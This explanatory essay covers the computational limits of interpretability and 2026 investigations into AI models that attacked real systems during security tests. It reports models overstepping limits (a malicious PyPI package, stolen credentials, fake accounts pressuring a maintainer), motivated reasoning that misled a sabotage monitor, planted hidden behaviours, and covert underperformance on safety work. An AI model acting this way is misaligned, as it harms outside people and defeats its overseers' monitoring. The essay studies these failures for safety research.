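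A typical task is to find the smallest set of neurons that still gives the same answer when all the others are removed. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues explained has 512 neurons, which form 2^512 possible sets, or about 10^154. A clever method might not have to try every set, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that many tasks of this kind are NP-hard. An efficient method that solved every case of such a task would also solve many other problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, for which nobody has found an efficient method in decades. Most computer scientists believe none exists. Some of the tasks are even harder, and many remain hard even if the network has only a few layers or an approximate answer is enough.

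Unlike Rice's theorem, these results don't rule out a procedure that always works. Trying every set of neurons would eventually give the answer, but it would take far too long.

NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. Any efficient method will probably fail on some networks, but those may be nothing like the networks that training produces. Nanda and colleagues, for example, found the addition network's algorithm by recognising the waves in its activations, without searching through sets of neurons.

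A researcher may not need the smallest circuit either, and Adolfi and colleagues found that some less demanding tasks can be solved efficiently. For example, a researcher could remove the 512 neurons one at a time until the network's answer to a particular question changes. The set left just before the change still gives the original answer and includes at least one neuron it can't do without. Finding this set takes at most 512 checks, provided the answer changes at some point. The set may be much larger than necessary and may not work for any other question. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes automatic searches with provable guarantees about the circuits they find.

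Worst cases matter more when someone has a reason to create one. A developer who wants to hide a behaviour can design the network so that the usual searches miss that behaviour. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, even an investigator with full access to a network's weights can't be guaranteed to detect every planted behaviour.

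## What could investigators conclude when they had the whole record?

In 2026, Anthropic investigated several of its Claude models, which had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. It had the models' weights, their training data, and transcripts of what they had read, written and done. It could also restart a model from any point in a transcript and examine its activations. The hardest question was whether Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, believed it was in a simulation.

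### What the models did

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four incidents. In each, a model had to find a secret piece of data on a fictional organisation's computers. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave it access.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

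In one of the other incidents, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped after recognising the company's name. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into an outside system, but Anthropic has studied that case less closely.

Even with all the transcripts, Anthropic didn't find every incident at first. It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in July and missed the Opus 4.6 case, which turned up in August while staff were collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as severe. People can't read that many transcripts, so this result depends on how well the filter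 and Claude detect such cases.

### Why the July account changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said that it and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about internet access. Mythos 5 had repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes between actions. Anthropic took this to be what the model believed.

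By the end of August, Anthropic had added two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had not yet done most of its analysis.

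Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled an automatic monitor. Anthropic tested one that reads transcripts afterwards and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

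### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed fresh copies of the model the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only three of the actions Anthropic counted, or about 1%. In 72% it treated the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't address the question.

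One of the three exceptions came at action 81 of almost 1,900. The model wrote that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

Mythos 5 was therefore able to recognise the evidence, but something about its situation kept it from doing so. The fresh copies differed in two ways, however, because they lacked the earlier transcript and were asked directly whether the output was real. Even an unbiased model might answer correctly when asked but not raise the question by itself.

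The internal research model gives a fairer comparison because it spent part of its run testing whether the internet was real. It described 31% of its evidence from that period as real, while a separate copy judged 66% of the same evidence to be real. This gap is smaller, but it's harder to explain by saying that the model hadn't considered the question.

A more basic limit of reading the chain of thought is that models don't write down everything that affects their answers. Anthropic found no sign in the text that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, but a model that knew might not have written that down.

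### Asking the model at paused points

The investigators also cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a question from a person and collected the model's answers. They asked, for example, whether its actions might affect real systems.

Soon after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, around action 70, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in as many as 88% of its answers. By action 250, the figure had dropped to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary so that the model can continue. The internet was real throughout, so the jump came from a change in the text the model was reading.

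The answers also depended on how the question was worded. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. The company takes this as a hint that the model suppresses its concerns when it talks to people. But telling a model that its answer is private may also suggest to it that there is something to admit.

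In some answers, Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of real harm, and the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% chance that its target was real, but when challenged, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

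Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This assumes the model had the same belief both times. A question becomes part of the input, so it may change the state it is supposed to reveal, much as an investigator's questions can influence a rehosted chat.

Opus 4.7's answers varied greatly with the question. In 75% of samples, it answered that it was authorised to access the real company's system. When the investigators asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it had no authorisation.

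### Changing the evidence

Anthropic edited the transcript, reran Mythos 5 many times from the edited point, and had another model classify what Mythos 5 did. This method, called resampling, doesn't depend on the model's account of itself.

At action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, investigators added evidence that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. The edits also made no clear difference to its actions at action 58, when it was still exploring.

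The 88% is a share of reruns, not the probability the model assigned to the target being real. In many of those reruns, the model may have written only that the target could be real. The result therefore fits either a model that ignores whether the target is real or one that continues unless it is nearly certain of doing harm.

A stronger edit helps separate these possibilities. The investigators added a line to a tool's output stating that the machine at the other end was a live host on the public internet, not a replica. In reruns with this line, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. So the difference between real and simulated did affect the model's behaviour, but only unambiguous evidence deterred it.

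In another experiment, the investigators left that question out and inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. They varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the point they were testing.

| Model turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

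The reminder gave no information about whether the internet was real, yet it usually stopped the model when it was the last thing in the text. After three turns, it failed more often than it worked. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction.

Resampling also made the internal research model's behaviour look less reassuring. In the original transcript, the model recognised a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran it from that moment for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original outcome was apparently an unlikely one. Anthropic doesn't know whether the model would have stopped eventually in the other reruns. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 200 actions would be 1 − 0.945^20, or about 68%. If the same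 cause kept the model going each time, it might never have stopped.

Opus 4.7 responded mainly to whether access was permitted. In reruns of the unedited transcript, it kept accessing the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing an established business barely changed the rate, to 67%. Adding a banner saying that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved reading public pages or user data. Two models had attacked real systems, but different information deterred each of them.

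In the longer reruns, a Claude model invented the tools' replies, which may have been unrealistic. The reruns also began partway through a transcript, so some of the bad behaviour may have come from the model continuing what was already there. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between edited versions, because a consistent error by the classifying model would affect both sides.

### What the activations added

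Anthropic used two tools to get evidence that didn't come from the model's own statements. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) translate activations into text. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word, so a high score for "perhaps" suggests that the model represents something like uncertainty.

The template lens showed raised scores for words such as "perhaps" and "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, and at 8.2% of positions in comparable sentences. The NLA results are consistent with this. The model explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the NLA's description indicated that something was real, although the nearby text did not.

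In one case, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real payment page that had loaded. The model may have doubted its own claim. But "real" might mean only that the page looked genuine or worked properly, which would also be true of a good simulation. Investigators could judge this better if they knew how often NLAs describe things as real when a model is in a simulation.

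Anthropic also looked at answers in which Mythos 5 wrote that its actions were harmless. In 103 of the 2,430 answers (4%), the NLA repeatedly described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the NLA may just have described the text, because the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, and it would probably have carried on afterwards.

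For the internal research model, the investigators found the same signal in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it wouldn't attack a real target but carried on with its task anyway. They found no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. Ten answers is a small number, however, and the two groups of answers also differ in content.

Anthropic says the interpretability results are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest that Mythos 5's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. Even after July, the company most trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But it now compares what the model wrote with what it did under different conditions.

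The investigators can now say a good deal about how Mythos 5's behaviour depended on its context. They can predict, for example, that a fresh reminder of scope will usually stop it in this situation and that a few doubtful certificates won't. They can't conclude that it believed it was in a simulation, or that it secretly knew it wasn't. It may have had no settled belief, only a tendency to say and do different things depending on the text in its context. Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief, and more activation data wouldn't settle that disagreement by itself.

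### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the biased reasoning. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that it was in a simulation. Most of these episodes were computer-use tasks on mock websites, so it was right that it was in a simulation. Some of the tasks were faulty and had no proper solution, so the model tried things such as guessing passwords.

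The behaviour became less common during training, which weakens this otherwise promising explanation. Milder kinds of biased reasoning didn't increase either, which suggests that training didn't consistently reward them. Anthropic thinks that training mostly in simulations may make models assume they are in one whenever they are unsure, though it hasn't shown that this caused the incident.

The clearest evidence came from changing the training. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more exercises in respecting boundaries, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for giving up. Another model then scored each version's reasoning in simulated tests on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher meant more biased. The average score was 5.2 for the midway version, 2.8 for the version with extra exercises, and 4.1 for the finished model.

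Anthropic had removed early versions of these exercises from Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The missing exercises explain why training didn't correct the bias, but they don't explain where the bias came from. Anthropic found no single root cause. In November 2026, OpenAI likewise reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that it had not found the exact cause of its GPT-6 Astra model's weaker work on some safety research.

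### A second incident and outside investigators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, investigated Mythos 5 after a separate incident in its own tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

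In August, AISI's researchers said they weren't yet sure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Their later investigation focused on what the model said and did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues edited the summary from which the model continued its work, making as many as 16 changes to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

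After about four changes, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 changes, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models they tested also often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this mismatch between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

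Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument like this one, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of finishing the task.

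AISI's findings support Anthropic's, since a different team found a similar gap between what a model said and what it did in a different incident. But the two investigations share some weaknesses. AISI's reruns also used simulated tools, and its researchers relied heavily on the model's reasoning and answers, which they acknowledge they have no clear way to verify. They also say they couldn't have understood the incident at all without the written reasoning.

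METR is supposed to provide a more independent check on Anthropic's account. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR doesn't appear to have published findings on the incidents by early December 2026. Its October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, is separate, fairly light and based only on that risk report. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check Anthropic's interpretation of the text, but they would need the weights to check what it found in the activations.
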